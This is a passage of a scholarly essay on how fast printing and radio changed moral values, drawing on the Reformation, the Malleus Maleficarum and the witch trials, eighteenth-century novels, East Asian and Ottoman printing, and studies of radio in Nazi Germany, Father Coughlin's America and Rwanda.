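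Estimates made at the time vary just as widely. In the mid-1540s a London reformer estimated that his side made up less than a tenth of the city and a hundredth of the kingdom. In 1545 the botanist William Turner claimed that a third of the kingdom supported reform, but in the same passage he mentioned ten thousand or more honest men who rejected the old doctrine. Ten thousand would be well under one percent of a population of about three million. Ryrie thinks committed reformers were a small minority, while the share of people who sympathised with some of their ideas may have approached a third in some areas.

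In Ryrie's account, most English people never had a conversion experience, and their religion changed through small practical steps. The Crown relaxed the Lenten fast from 1538, and by the 1540s people were breaking it all over the country. After a 1549 law allowed clergy to marry, about 15 percent of parish clergy did so within four years. Somebody who had eaten meat in Lent, or stopped paying for prayers for the dead, had a reason to side with preachers who defended such behaviour. People could also go along with a change they did not think was right if they thought it was inevitable. In this way England, which was Catholic in the 1520s, had become more or less Protestant by the 1580s.

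Nicholas Tyacke's collection *England's Long Reformation* (1998) covers the years 1500 to 1800. A period that long makes sense if the Reformation ended only when the population understood and practised Protestant teaching, because preachers under Elizabeth I still complained that true believers were few. Haigh concluded that England had become a Protestant nation but not a nation of Protestants. Much of the disagreement over speed is therefore about whether to date the country's official change of religion or the change in what its people believed and practised.

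### Scotland's parish courts

Scotland officially adopted Protestantism in 1560, and Kümin considers it the most thoroughly reformed rural society in Europe. Each parish had a kirk session, a court of the minister and lay elders. It summoned drunkards, adulterers and people who missed church, and made them do public penance in front of their neighbours. It also helped the poor and sick. Visiting inspectors might come once a year or less, but the elders lived in the parish and could watch people all the time. In the long term, Scots seem to have accepted the values behind this discipline, though they kept many of their traditional pastimes.

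Similar courts worked less well elsewhere. In Basel's villages, neighbours called the elders snitches. In 1639 the pastor of Kápolna, in Transylvania, reported that his elders thought a fine of wine was enough for most offences and refused to punish swearing or sex outside marriage. Transylvania's princes distrusted strong church courts and did little to support them. The effect of the same printed catechism depended a good deal on who enforced it.

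### What went quickly and what lasted

Within a generation, the Reformation removed masses for the dead, the cult of the saints and the veneration of images from official worship, and changed services from Latin to the local language. But Lutheran churches kept more of Catholic worship than their theology might suggest. Zeeden's *Faith and Act* traces the Catholic forms that survived in Lutheran church rules, which may be one reason parishioners in the Palatinate could not tell the two religions apart.

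Beliefs about help and protection lasted much longer. In 1557, about twenty years after the official change, a Danish bishop complained that country people still prayed to the Virgin Mary and went on pilgrimages. German villagers consulted healers and used charms into the seventeenth century. Some Lutherans told stories of Luther's portrait weeping or surviving a fire, like those Catholics told about their saints.

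A mass for the dead needed a priest and an endowment, so a government could end it by seizing the money, whereas a charm for a sick cow needed only a neighbour who knew the words. Ryrie makes a similar point about fasting, which took constant effort to keep up and made less sense as fewer people did it.

New moral rules met the most resistance. In Brandenburg-Ansbach-Kulmbach, a Lutheran territory in Franconia, villagers strongly resisted officials' attempts to regulate sexual behaviour, drinking and festivities. Villagers under Bern also strongly resisted such discipline, although they generally welcomed the preaching.

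### The range of lags

The table counts from the official change in each place and from Gutenberg's Bible of 1455. The figures are approximate.

| Place and historian | Official change | When most people had changed | Lag from official change | Lag from 1455 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, Elton | 1534 | by 1553 | about 20 years | about 100 years |
| England, Ryrie | 1534 | about 1580 | about 45 years | about 125 years |
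| Brandenburg-Ansbach-Kulmbach, Kümin | 1528 | after 1600 | over 70 years | over 145 years |
| Lutheran Germany, Strauss | 1520s | not by about 1620 | over 90 years | over 165 years |
| Upper Hessia, Kümin | 1526 | after 1648 | over 120 years | over 190 years |

The rows measure slightly different things. The English figures mark when most people had stopped being Catholic in any strong sense, whereas Strauss looked for changes in people's character and conduct. The Upper Hessia row ends when villagers came to think of themselves as distinctly Lutheran, which Kümin attributes to contact with Calvinist neighbours. Elton's date is the least secure, because England returned to Catholicism without a general revolt after Mary I came to the throne in 1553.

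Most of the longer lags are consistent with beliefs changing mainly as younger generations replaced older ones. Church inspectors in the Palatinate in 1556 compared pastors raised as Catholics to old wineskins that could not hold new wine, and the elector's council put its hopes in the schools. Duffy thought that by the end of the 1570s England had a generation that had known nothing but the new religion. Even a small revision of Basel's catechism took hold among the young first, while older people kept the words they had learned. If most people's convictions are fixed by early adulthood, cheaper books could have made the teaching available sooner, but the change would still have had to wait for the older generation to die.

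## Printing and moral change outside the Reformation

The Reformation alone cannot show whether printing generally changes moral values. The same presses served other causes, and printers in East Asia had worked for centuries before Gutenberg without setting off a Reformation. The European witch trials are a useful comparison because they spread through many of the towns where people read Luther, and because hardly anybody would now defend the value that changed.

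### The witch-hunters' handbook

Europeans had long believed that some people could harm their neighbours by magic, but medieval courts seldom pursued them. In the fifteenth century, theologians developed a harsher doctrine, teaching that witches had made a pact with the devil and belonged to a conspiracy against Christian society, and that magistrates therefore had a duty to pursue them. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft, and about 45,000 of them died.

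Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, set out this doctrine in the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Evil-Doers"), first printed in Speyer in 1487. He added practical advice on investigating and convicting suspects, and endorsed methods that courts ordinarily forbade, including torture and the use of hearsay. Most witch-hunting manuals had a single edition, but printers had issued this one 28 times by 1620, and more than 800 copies survive.

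In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), the sociologists Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao tested whether the book spread the trials. They collected data on 553 cities from 1400 to 1679, but their analysis stops in 1650, when their catalogue of printed books ends. For each year, they recorded whether each city held its first witch trial, and they dropped the city from the data after that. About a quarter of the cities ever held one, so the chance of a first trial in any given year was about one in a thousand.

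They measured exposure to the book by counting the editions printed anywhere in the previous ten years, then counted again with more weight on those printed nearby. They did the same for the number of people courts had recently tried. The model also included each city's place in the trade network, its form of government, the weather, and battles between Protestants and Catholics.

The table converts some of their estimates into multiples of a city's odds of holding a first trial. For countable variables, the figure is the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise. Under the model, there is an 89 percent probability that the true value lies within the range.

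| Factor | Odds multiplied by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Editions of the *Malleus*, past ten years | 1.3 | 1.03 to 1.7 |
| The same editions, weighted towards nearby printers | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| People tried anywhere, past ten years | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| People tried, weighted towards nearby places | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| Trade links to other well-connected cities | 12 | 1.4 to 109 |
| Free or imperial city | 4.8 | 1.8 to 13 |
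| Member of the Hanseatic League | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.3 |
| Warmer growing season than usual | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.05 |

A rise from about one recent edition to nearly three raised the odds by 30 percent, a small change when the chance was one in a thousand. Trials in neighbouring places mattered far more. They seem to have reassured councils that a hunt was acceptable and feasible, whereas distant trials did not have this effect. The estimate for trade links is too imprecise to show much more than its direction.

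The evidence for the book's influence is also of a weaker kind. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the result depends entirely on timing. First trials were more common in the decades after printers had issued the *Malleus*, but anything else that became more common in those decades could produce the same pattern. If reading the book led to trials, one might expect cities near the printers to have started first, but they did not. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that books travel well and that the catalogue gives the place of printing but not where the copies went. That is reasonable, but it means the data cannot separate the book's influence from that of other changes in the same period.

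Printers may also have reissued Kramer's book because witch hunts had created buyers for it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues point out that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. But hunts elsewhere could still have created the demand, since Kramer wrote in Latin and printers could sell a Latin book all over Europe.

The delay varied widely. The city council of Nuremberg was consulting the *Malleus* by 1489. Emperor Charles V's law code made harmful magic a capital offence in 1532, 45 years after the first edition. The large hunts came later, at Wiesensteig in 1562, Trier from 1581, and Würzburg and Bamberg in the 1620s. Printers issued no edition between 1520 and 1574, so the Wiesensteig hunt began some forty years after the most recent one. When Doten-Snitker and colleagues counted only the editions of the previous five years,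 they found no link with trials. They concluded that people needed time to read the book and pass on its ideas.

Other explanations do not involve the book. The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ argue that Catholic and Protestant authorities competed for followers by showing that they could protect people from witches. The new results partly support this, because first trials were more common when there had been many religious battles, but battles close to a city made a trial there less likely. An older theory holds that people blamed witches for failed harvests. Neither temperature nor rainfall predicted trials in cities, but much of the persecution took place in villages that the data do not cover.

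Theologians had developed the doctrine of witchcraft before printing, and in 1484, three years before his book appeared, Kramer took part in an investigation at Ravensburg that ended in the execution of two women. Printing probably carried the doctrine from a small circle of churchmen to town magistrates, who acted on it mostly when neighbouring towns did.

### Novels and the rights of man

The *Malleus* gave its readers instructions, but the historian Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that eighteenth-century novels changed moral values without a political programme. She argues that they taught readers to feel that strangers had inner lives like their own, and that without this feeling nobody could have found equal rights self-evident.

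Her main examples are Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and *Clarissa* (1747–48) and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761). All three novels tell their stories through the characters' letters. Pamela, a maid, writes to her parents about an employer who is trying to seduce her. With no narrator between her and the reader, a gentleman who would not normally have wondered what a servant felt read hundreds of pages of her feelings in her own words. A retired officer told Rousseau that he had never wept "such delicious tears" as he did over Julie's death. *Julie* had gone through 115 French editions by 1800. The number of new novels published in France rose from 8 in 1701 to 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789.

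The phrase "rights of man" came into wider use in French after Rousseau used it in *The Social Contract* in 1762. Attitudes to judicial torture changed in the same decades. Montesquieu attacked it in 1748, and by the 1780s reformers treated its abolition as an essential part of the new doctrine of rights. According to the historian David Bell, reviewing Hunt in the London Review of Books, Voltaire at first did not think it worth mentioning that the Protestant Jean Calas had died on the wheel, but within a few years he called the punishment inhuman.

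The American Declaration of Independence came 36 years after *Pamela*, and the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen came 49 years after it. Both came more than three centuries after Gutenberg. The shorter lags are the relevant ones because Hunt's argument is about a kind of book. They also show that the arrival of a medium may be the wrong starting point when its effect depends on a form that writers invent much later.

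The chronology fits her argument only loosely. By her own account, the epistolary novel surged between the 1760s and the 1780s, mostly after the new phrase had appeared. Rousseau also published *Julie* and *The Social Contract* within about a year of each other, so he can hardly have needed the public's response to the first to write the second. This weakens her case only a little, because she is explaining why the public accepted the idea. She concedes that there is no easy way to prove or even measure how reading changed people in the eighteenth century.

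Bell raises two harder problems. In the same decades, actors stopped addressing their audiences and began to perform as if nobody were watching, and painters showed figures absorbed in what they were doing. If several arts changed in the same way at once, the novel may have been one result of a wider change rather than its cause. Bell suspects that weakening belief in human sinfulness contributed a great deal to that wider change. He also asks why people who read no novels embraced the rights of man. French peasants, who made up as much as 80 percent of the population, seldom read novels, yet in 1790 a speaker in Toulouse addressed National Guardsmen in the local dialect about equal rights. Many leaders of the counter-revolution had certainly read novels.

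Samuel Moyn, another historian, argues that the link between compassion and rights is itself loose. He points out in The Nation that talk of rights descends from Stoic philosophy, Christian natural law and seventeenth-century political theory, and that sympathy for suffering does not explain the right to property or to free speech. Compassion was also used to justify violence, as when petitioners from the Paris Commune urged the National Convention during the Terror to be inhuman out of love for humanity. Moyn dates human rights in the modern sense to the 1970s, when international campaigns began to invoke them against governments. By that dating, they emerged more than two centuries after *Pamela*, and the novels were at most a remote precondition.

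Experiments with present-day readers modestly support Hunt. *Reading prosocial content in books and adolescents' prosocial behavior*, a study of Chinese adolescents, cites a review of many experiments in which reading fiction slightly improved people's understanding of others. But understanding others better does not necessarily make people kinder. The paper also cites three studies of whether stories made readers kinder to animals, of which one found a gain and two found the opposite.

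### Which came first, the feeling or the revolution

Nicolas Baumard, who had argued that affluence produced the religions of the Axial Age, offered a similar explanation for modern democracy. *The psychological origins of the first modern revolutions* (2020), an account from ENS, the Paris institute where he works, describes how he and Mauricio Martins analysed about 2,000 English and French plays from three centuries. They used software to track the ratio between words associated with cooperation, such as those for sympathy and trust, and words associated with domination. They chose plays because there were too few early novels.

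The ratio rose in both countries, and the rise sped up before the English Civil War began in 1642 and before the French Revolution of 1789. This timing suggests that new political institutions were not the only reason people came to value cooperation. Cooperative language generally became more common as income per person grew. Martins and Baumard infer that better living standards led people to value cooperation, and that political change followed.

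Hunt and Baumard both expect humane fiction to come before revolution, so the order of events cannot decide between them. Hunt thinks fiction changes its readers, while Baumard thinks it mainly reflects a change that wealth has already made in authors and audiences. The English result favours Baumard to some extent, since the rise before 1642 came a century before *Pamela* and in plays, which people mostly heard rather than read. But the evidence covers only two revolutions, and a rise already under way will precede almost any later event, so much depends on the acceleration. Word counts also cannot show whether an audience approved of a line or whether a censor had removed lines expressing the opposite view.

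ENS's *Why is our love for love growing?* (2022) summarises a later project by Baumard's team, which compiled a database of literary fiction covering 19 regions and 3,800 years. Love became more important in the medieval and early modern literature of Europe, China, India, Japan and the Arabic- and Persian-speaking lands, and the increase accompanied economic development. Arabic and Persian literature of those centuries circulated in manuscript. The shift in feeling is hard to credit to the press because it appears both with and without printing, though romantic love is not a moral value in the same sense as equal rights.

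Humane language did not increase steadily once it had become established. The economist Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, searched 15 million books in six languages from 1800 to 2000. In every language, the share of words about care and fairness minus the share about loyalty and authority fell by two to three standard deviations, though it partly recovered in the later twentieth century in at least four of them. Books are an imperfect measure, because the mix of books published changes and a word such as "justice" may appear in a legal manual. Jetter's result still weakens the claim that two centuries of mass printing steadily widened people's moral concern.

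### Printing under the Chinese and Korean states

Chinese printers carved whole pages into wooden blocks, a method that suited a script with thousands of characters. The oldest surviving printed book with a date is a copy of the Buddhist *Diamond Sutra* from 868. Between 932 and 953, officials printed the Confucian classics under the minister Feng Dao, and from 971 the new Song dynasty had some 130,000 blocks cut for the Buddhist canon. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, but blocks remained the usual method because a printer could store them and print more copies when buyers came.

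The Chinese government never had a monopoly on printing. Monasteries, families and commercial firms also printed, and the firms of Jianyang in Fujian sold cheap books across the empire. The Song state banned the private printing of some material, including calendars and writings on border defence, but could not stop it altogether. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China from the 1580s, was struck by how many books there were and how little they cost.

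Moral teaching did change in these centuries. Neo-Confucian scholars, above all Zhu Xi (1130–1200), put self-cultivation at the centre of ethics and urged families to replace Buddhist funerals with Confucian ones. In 1313, some 360 years after the classics were printed, the government made Zhu Xi's commentaries the basis of the civil service examinations. This strengthened the existing order, since success under the new teaching meant serving the emperor.

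The examinations also help to explain why competition among printers had different results in China and Germany. Dittmar and Seabold found that German cities with rival printers took up Protestant ideas more readily. Jianyang's printers competed fiercely too, but their most dependable customers were students who needed the official commentaries. Chinese readers did buy dissenting books. Li Zhi's books, which mocked conventional Confucian morality, sold well around 1600, and printers kept issuing them after he died in prison in 1602 and the court ordered them burned. But he had no ruler like Frederick the Wise to protect him, and no rival territory adopted his views.

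Korea had metal type by the thirteenth century. The oldest surviving book printed with it, an anthology of Buddhist teachings called *Jikji*, was made at a temple near Cheongju in 1377. The Joseon dynasty, founded in 1392, replaced Buddhism with Confucianism as the state doctrine, closed many monasteries and seized their land. This official break was as sharp as most in the Reformation, but the throne and its officials made it without popular pamphlets. The court set up its own type foundry in 1403 and mostly printed small runs for officials and schools.

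One Korean book is an unusually clear test of printing as moral instruction. In 1428 a man in Jinju killed his father. King Sejong took the crime as a sign that his subjects had not learned filial duty, and ordered a collection of illustrated stories about devoted children, loyal ministers and faithful wives. Officials distributed it in 1434, with pictures for people who could not read, and a version in the Korean alphabet followed in 1481. The wider change was slow, according to the historian Martina Deuchler's *The Confucian Transformation of Korea* (1992). In the early Joseon period daughters inherited equally with sons and could share in the rites for their parents. Eldest sons had not clearly taken over both until the later seventeenth century.

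The change came about 250 years after the book, even though the state controlled the presses, the schools and the courts. The law probably had more effect than the stories, since from the late fifteenth century the sons of widows who remarried could not hold office. As in the Lutheran villages, rulers could change the official doctrine within a few years, but families took generations to change their inheritance and worship to match.

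### Why the Ottomans printed late

Printing reached the Ottoman Empire early, but not in the Arabic script that most of its Muslims read. Jewish refugees from Spain had a Hebrew press in Istanbul by 1493. Armenian printers followed in 1567 and a Greek press in 1627. The first Ottoman press to print for Muslims in Arabic script opened only after 1727, when Sultan Ahmed III authorised İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, to run it.

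Historians long attributed the gap to a ban on printing, supposedly issued by Bayezid II in the 1480s and renewed by Selim I in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces this story to early modern European writers. Nineteenth-century Ottomans then adopted it, and twentieth-century historians repeated it until it looked established. Schwartz concludes that the surviving sources do not support a ban, and that Europeans were looking for a reason why a rival civilisation had failed to do as they did.

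European visitors did report that the Turks were reluctant to print their scriptures. Around 1560 the Habsburg ambassador Ogier de Busbecq wrote that they thought their scriptures "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed" (quoted in Pearse 2009, *Printing banned by Islam?*). Pearse also reports the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that the supposed ban may have applied only to non-Muslims printing in the language of the ruling Muslims. That would fit the existence of Hebrew and Armenian presses, but it is a conjecture.

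The best remaining case for official obstruction, which does not depend on a lost decree, comes from the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin. In 2012 they argued that sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and that cheap books would have weakened the scholars' hold on knowledge. The terms of 1727 fit this argument because they excluded the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet and works of Islamic law, but the exclusions could also reflect scholars' dislike of errors in sacred texts. Low demand was probably also a problem. Müteferrika issued 17 titles by 1742, chiefly dictionaries, histories and works on geography, mostly in runs of 500 to 1,000 copies. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan listed ten benefits of printing in his decree and expected books to become numerous, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest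 only in the nineteenth century.

Schwartz objects both to the usual answer to why the Ottomans did not print and to the question itself, which she argues still assumes that print would have revolutionised their society. Critics of Ogburn's cultural lag made a similar objection. The empire had a large manuscript trade that served its readers. *Meaningful Mediums* by Schwartz calls Cairo the first Ottoman city with a sustained urban print culture, but copyists there kept working alongside the government press of the 1820s and the commercial presses of the 1850s.

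Events after presses spread among Muslims still offer some support for the view that print caused moral change. The historian Francis Robinson argued in 1993 that Muslims had resisted printing because their scholars passed on knowledge in person, with a pupil reciting a text to a teacher who then licensed the pupil to teach it. Printed books let people study scripture without such a teacher, and in Robinson's account new interpreters of Islam used them to bypass the traditional scholars. In 1898 Rashid Rida founded the journal *al-Manar* in Cairo, which urged Muslims to return to the Qur'an and the practice of the first generations in place of inherited legal opinions. The journal appeared about 75 years after the government press began work and about 40 years after the commercial presses did. The first interval is close to the one between Gutenberg and Luther, but by 1898 Egypt also had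 state schools and railways and was under British occupation, and Rida was writing partly in response to European power.

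## Radio and mass politics

Regular public broadcasting began in the United States in 1920 and in Germany in 1923. Listeners did not need to know how to read, and one speaker could reach a whole country in one evening, so radio did not depend on people like the preachers and pedlars who carried Luther's message to the illiterate. Its effects are also easier to measure. Signals weaken with distance and hills block them, so one village could receive a station while a similar village nearby could not, for reasons that had little to do with the villagers' beliefs. Several economists have used such differences to estimate radio's effects. They have mostly studied votes and violence, which leave records, and found effects within weeks or a few years. It is much harder to tell whether radio changed what listeners thought was right.

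### From all-powerful media to limited effects

Between the world wars, many observers feared that the mass media could make the public believe almost anything. First World War propaganda had impressed them, and Hitler's rise seemed to confirm the fear. Textbooks later called this the "hypodermic needle" theory, because it treated a message as something injected into every listener with the same result. Historians of media research have found few scholars who held so crude a version.

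Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist from Vienna, tested the idea during the American presidential campaign of 1940. His team interviewed a panel of about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month until the election. Only about 8 percent switched parties, while the campaign reinforced the existing choice of more than half. People also tended to listen to the candidate they already supported. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz later argued in *Personal Influence* (1955) that ideas travel in two steps, from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow the news closely, and from them to friends and relatives. By 1960 most American researchers believed that the media had limited effects and mainly reinforced existing views.

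The Erie County result is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Selb and Munzert (2018) point out in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* that American presidential campaigns are among the least likely places to find a strong effect, because neither side usually has a clear advantage. The Erie County study also lasted only seven months, so it could not detect slow change, and it mainly tracked votes, which people can change without changing their moral values.

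Lazarsfeld's distinction between confirming voters and converting them is still useful for separating mobilisation, which gets people to act on values they already hold, from value change. Suppose a radio talk leads a man to report his Jewish neighbour to the police. The talk mobilised him if he already hated Jews, but changed his values if he had thought of them as his equals. The police file would look the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence. An effect that appears only among people who already agreed with the message is probably mobilisation. An effect that persists after the broadcasts stop, and extends to matters the broadcasts never mentioned, is more likely to be a change in values.

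### German radio under two governments

The most detailed study of radio in this period is *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by the economist Maja Adena and four colleagues. They calculated radio signal strength across Germany and compared places with good and bad reception.

The Weimar government influenced radio stations, and from 1929 they carried political news that favoured it. The Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was better. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took over the stations and used them in the campaign for the election of 5 March. Within five weeks the effect had reversed, and support for the Nazis was higher where reception was better.

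This is good evidence against the idea that radio favours any particular politics, since the same transmitters and receivers had opposite effects under different owners. Places with good reception differed from places without it, but a permanent difference would not explain why the effect changed direction. The size of the reversal is harder to interpret. Hostile news had kept some potential Nazi voters away from the party, so some of the gain may have come from that news ending. The police were also arresting Communists by then, and Nazi stormtroopers were beating up opponents, so a vote for Hitler in March 1933 is poor evidence of conviction.

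Adena and colleagues found that once the dictatorship was established, radio helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews. Radio propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Most of this looks like mobilisation of existing prejudice rather than a change in values. The backfiring also points to existing values, because people who reject a message more firmly after hearing it must have some value that it offends.

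### What Hitler's speeches added

Hitler had almost no access to radio before 1933, so he had to reach people in person. Selb and Munzert counted 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933. They estimate total attendance at 4.5 million or more. The Nazi share of the vote rose from less than 3 percent in 1928 to more than 37 percent in July 1932, and many historians have inferred that his speeches won votes.

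The Nazi party chose where to send Hitler, so simply comparing towns he visited with towns he did not would be misleading. Selb and Munzert first worked out what made a visit likely, including the size of the electorate, the distance to an airfield and whether his propaganda chief, Joseph Goebbels, had also spoken there. They then paired each county within ten kilometres of a speech with a similar county farther away, and compared how the vote had changed in each. Most estimated effects were within one percentage point of the electorate in either direction, and hardly any could be distinguished from zero.

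The presidential runoff of April 1932 was the exception. President Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances across the country. These speeches won him votes, but far too few to beat Hindenburg. As in the reversal on German radio a year later, one side briefly had the public's attention almost to itself. The result also fits Lazarsfeld's findings, because rival messages tend to cancel out in an ordinary campaign.

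The method can only detect differences between places, so it would miss any effect Hitler had on the whole country at once. Selb and Munzert think that effect was small, since most newspapers and the radio were hostile to him and the party's own newspaper sold few copies. There are also signs in their 1930 data on individual municipalities of small gains very close to the venues, which faded with distance. The speeches may also have raised money or recruited members without changing many votes. But if Hitler in person moved so few voters, it seems unlikely that a few years of speeches gave millions of Germans new moral values. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and people's detachment from the established parties.

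### Antisemitism among those who grew up under the Nazis

The best evidence that the Nazis changed values comes from people who were children at the time. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used a national survey from 1996 and 2006 that covered 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They classified respondents as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, which asked whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims.

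About 4 percent of all respondents were committed antisemites by this definition, compared with about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s. The gap remained after Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for education and other characteristics. People born in the 1920s also held more hostile views on average, although men in this group were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical men of that generation had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, and died in the war.

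These attitudes had lasted more than fifty years after the regime fell, although German schools and governments had condemned them for decades. They also affected other moral judgements, such as whether Jews should have equal rights. This is much closer to value change than to mobilisation. The lag was also short, since nobody could have spent more than twelve years under Nazi teaching, and the youngest members of the 1930s group were only six when the war ended.

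Two things limit the finding. About nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites, even though the regime devoted 45 of the 105 pages of its Hitler Youth handbook to racial ideology. This generation also lived through bombing, hunger and the loss of fathers, which could have affected its attitudes. But those experiences do not easily explain why anti-Jewish attitudes rose most among people from districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. In the third of places where those parties had done best, nearly 8 percent of all respondents were committed antisemites, compared with little more than 2 percent in the third where they had done worst.

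Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools were probably responsible, rather than radio or cinema, because they found much less evidence that attitudes depended on local exposure to the media. This fits the German evidence as a whole, in which radio affected what adults did and schools affected what children came to believe. The Lutheran reformers had likewise turned to schools when preaching disappointed them. But comparing places with good and poor reception is a weak test of radio, because children in villages with poor reception heard the same ideas at school and in the Hitler Youth. Radio could have changed values where reception was good without producing much difference between the two.

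### Father Coughlin's listeners

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, broadcast in a democracy and controlled only his own programme. In the 1930s he had about 30 million weekly listeners. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first but had turned against him by 1935, and his broadcasts became increasingly antisemitic and sympathetic to fascism.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that exposure to Coughlin's programme reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936. The estimate relies on differences in signal strength caused by the landscape, according to a Sciencenews.dk summary of the research (*Tianyi Wang*). Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, Roosevelt's share was about two percentage points lower, but he still won 46 of the 48 states.

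Coughlin's effect on votes was larger among Catholics. Voting data cannot show whether he mobilised people who already shared his outlook or persuaded Catholics who trusted him because he was a priest. Many of Luther's readers had similarly trusted him as a pastor before they read his attacks on the pope.

The effects also persisted after Coughlin left the air in 1940. Places more exposed to his broadcasts were more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. The effect evidently spread beyond voting, but it could still have been a lasting dislike of Roosevelt and his war, which is a political opinion rather than a moral value. Joining the Bund is better evidence of changed values, but its members were few and may already have been sympathetic to Nazism. Among the studies of radio and voting, this one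 comes closest to showing a change in what adults valued, though it doesn't establish one.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In July 1993 Hutu extremists in Rwanda launched a radio station called RTLM, which mixed popular music with attacks on the Tutsi minority. The genocide began in April 1994, and the station urged its listeners to take part. In about a hundred days, the killers murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

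The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much radio propaganda contributed to the Rwandan genocide. The first draft of his paper *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009) compared the number of people later prosecuted for genocide in villages where hills blocked the station's signal and in villages where they did not. The published version (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly a tenth of the violence. For militia killings, the effect on neighbouring villages was even larger than the direct effect on villages that could hear the station.

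The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular view of RTLM in 2007, after interviewing about two hundred convicted perpetrators. Most said that officials, militiamen or neighbours had recruited them in person. Straus concluded that the station had coordinated some of the killing and reinforced the extremists' message but could not explain the genocide. His conclusion is closer to the one-tenth estimate than it looks, because that estimate leaves nine-tenths to other causes.

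Another objection is that a signal map shows only where people could listen. Measuring actual listening would require knowing who owned a radio, who listened with neighbours and which stations they chose. If reception overstates listening, the real effect on each listener would be larger than estimated. The more serious risk is that reception was related to something else that affected the killing. A hill that blocks a signal can also slow a militia's lorry, so the estimate depends on how well Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for terrain.

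Even if the estimate is right, the station may have increased the violence without teaching anyone to hate. An earlier version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012), sets out a model in which a broadcast can increase violence by helping people to coordinate, apart from any persuasive effect. A man who wants to attack his neighbours may hold back if he expects to be alone. When he hears a popular station call for killing, he knows that others have heard it too and may join him. This explains how a station could matter so much within months, even if no listener's values changed.

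The table shows how long each effect took to appear, counted both from the start of broadcasting in the country and from the start of the message.

| Effect | Regular broadcasting began | The message began | Effect measured | Lag from broadcasting | Lag from message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer Nazi votes in Germany | 1923 | 1929 | 1930 | 7 years | about 1 year |
| More Nazi votes in Germany | 1923 | January 1933 | March 1933 | over 9 years | 5 weeks |
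| Fewer votes for Roosevelt | 1920 | by 1935 | November 1936 | 16 years | 1 to 2 years |
| More killing in Rwanda | early 1960s | July 1993 | April to July 1994 | over 30 years | 9 to 12 months |

The lags counted from the start of broadcasting mostly reflect when someone with a particular aim gained control of a station. The lags counted from the message are all short, but they measure the time until people acted. Neither kind of lag measures how long radio takes to change a moral value.

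### What listeners believed and what they thought others believed

The most careful test of whether radio can change values for the better also took place in Rwanda. For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Paluck randomly assigned Rwandan communities to hear one of two radio soap operas and followed them for a year. One was about two fictional communities in conflict, with messages about prejudice, violence and trauma, and the other was about health. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, but there were only about a dozen communities, so chance could have affected the results more than the number of listeners suggests.

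According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, Paluck distinguished between people's personal beliefs, their perceptions of social norms, and their behaviour. A personal belief might be that it is wrong to marry someone from the other group. A perceived norm is a view about other people, such as that local families accept these marriages. The two often differ, since a person can privately oppose such marriages and still think that most neighbours no longer mind.

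Compared with the health drama's audience, people who heard the reconciliation drama changed their view of the norms on intermarriage, open dissent, trust, empathy, cooperation and talking about trauma. They also behaved differently when each community received a stereo and a set of tapes to share at the end of the year. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to leave the decision about looking after the stereo and tapes to a local leader, whereas the reconciliation drama groups argued more and were more likely to propose managing them together. But according to the working paper, *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict with the media*, the programme "did little to influence listeners' personal beliefs".

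Listeners were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear, even though the country's government actively promotes unity, because listeners who wanted to please would presumably have changed their answers about their own beliefs as well. How much of the effect came from radio itself is less clear. People listened in groups and talked about the story, and those conversations may have mattered as much as the drama, much as Katz and Lazarsfeld would have expected. Listening together cannot explain the difference, since both sets of communities did it, but the reconciliation drama may have given people more to discuss.

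Radio can change behaviour quickly without changing values, partly by changing perceived norms, which are people's beliefs about what others accept. RTLM may have had some of its effect this way, because a station that treats killing as normal gives listeners a false idea of what their neighbours accept. Such a norm could disappear just as quickly once people learned that others did not share it.

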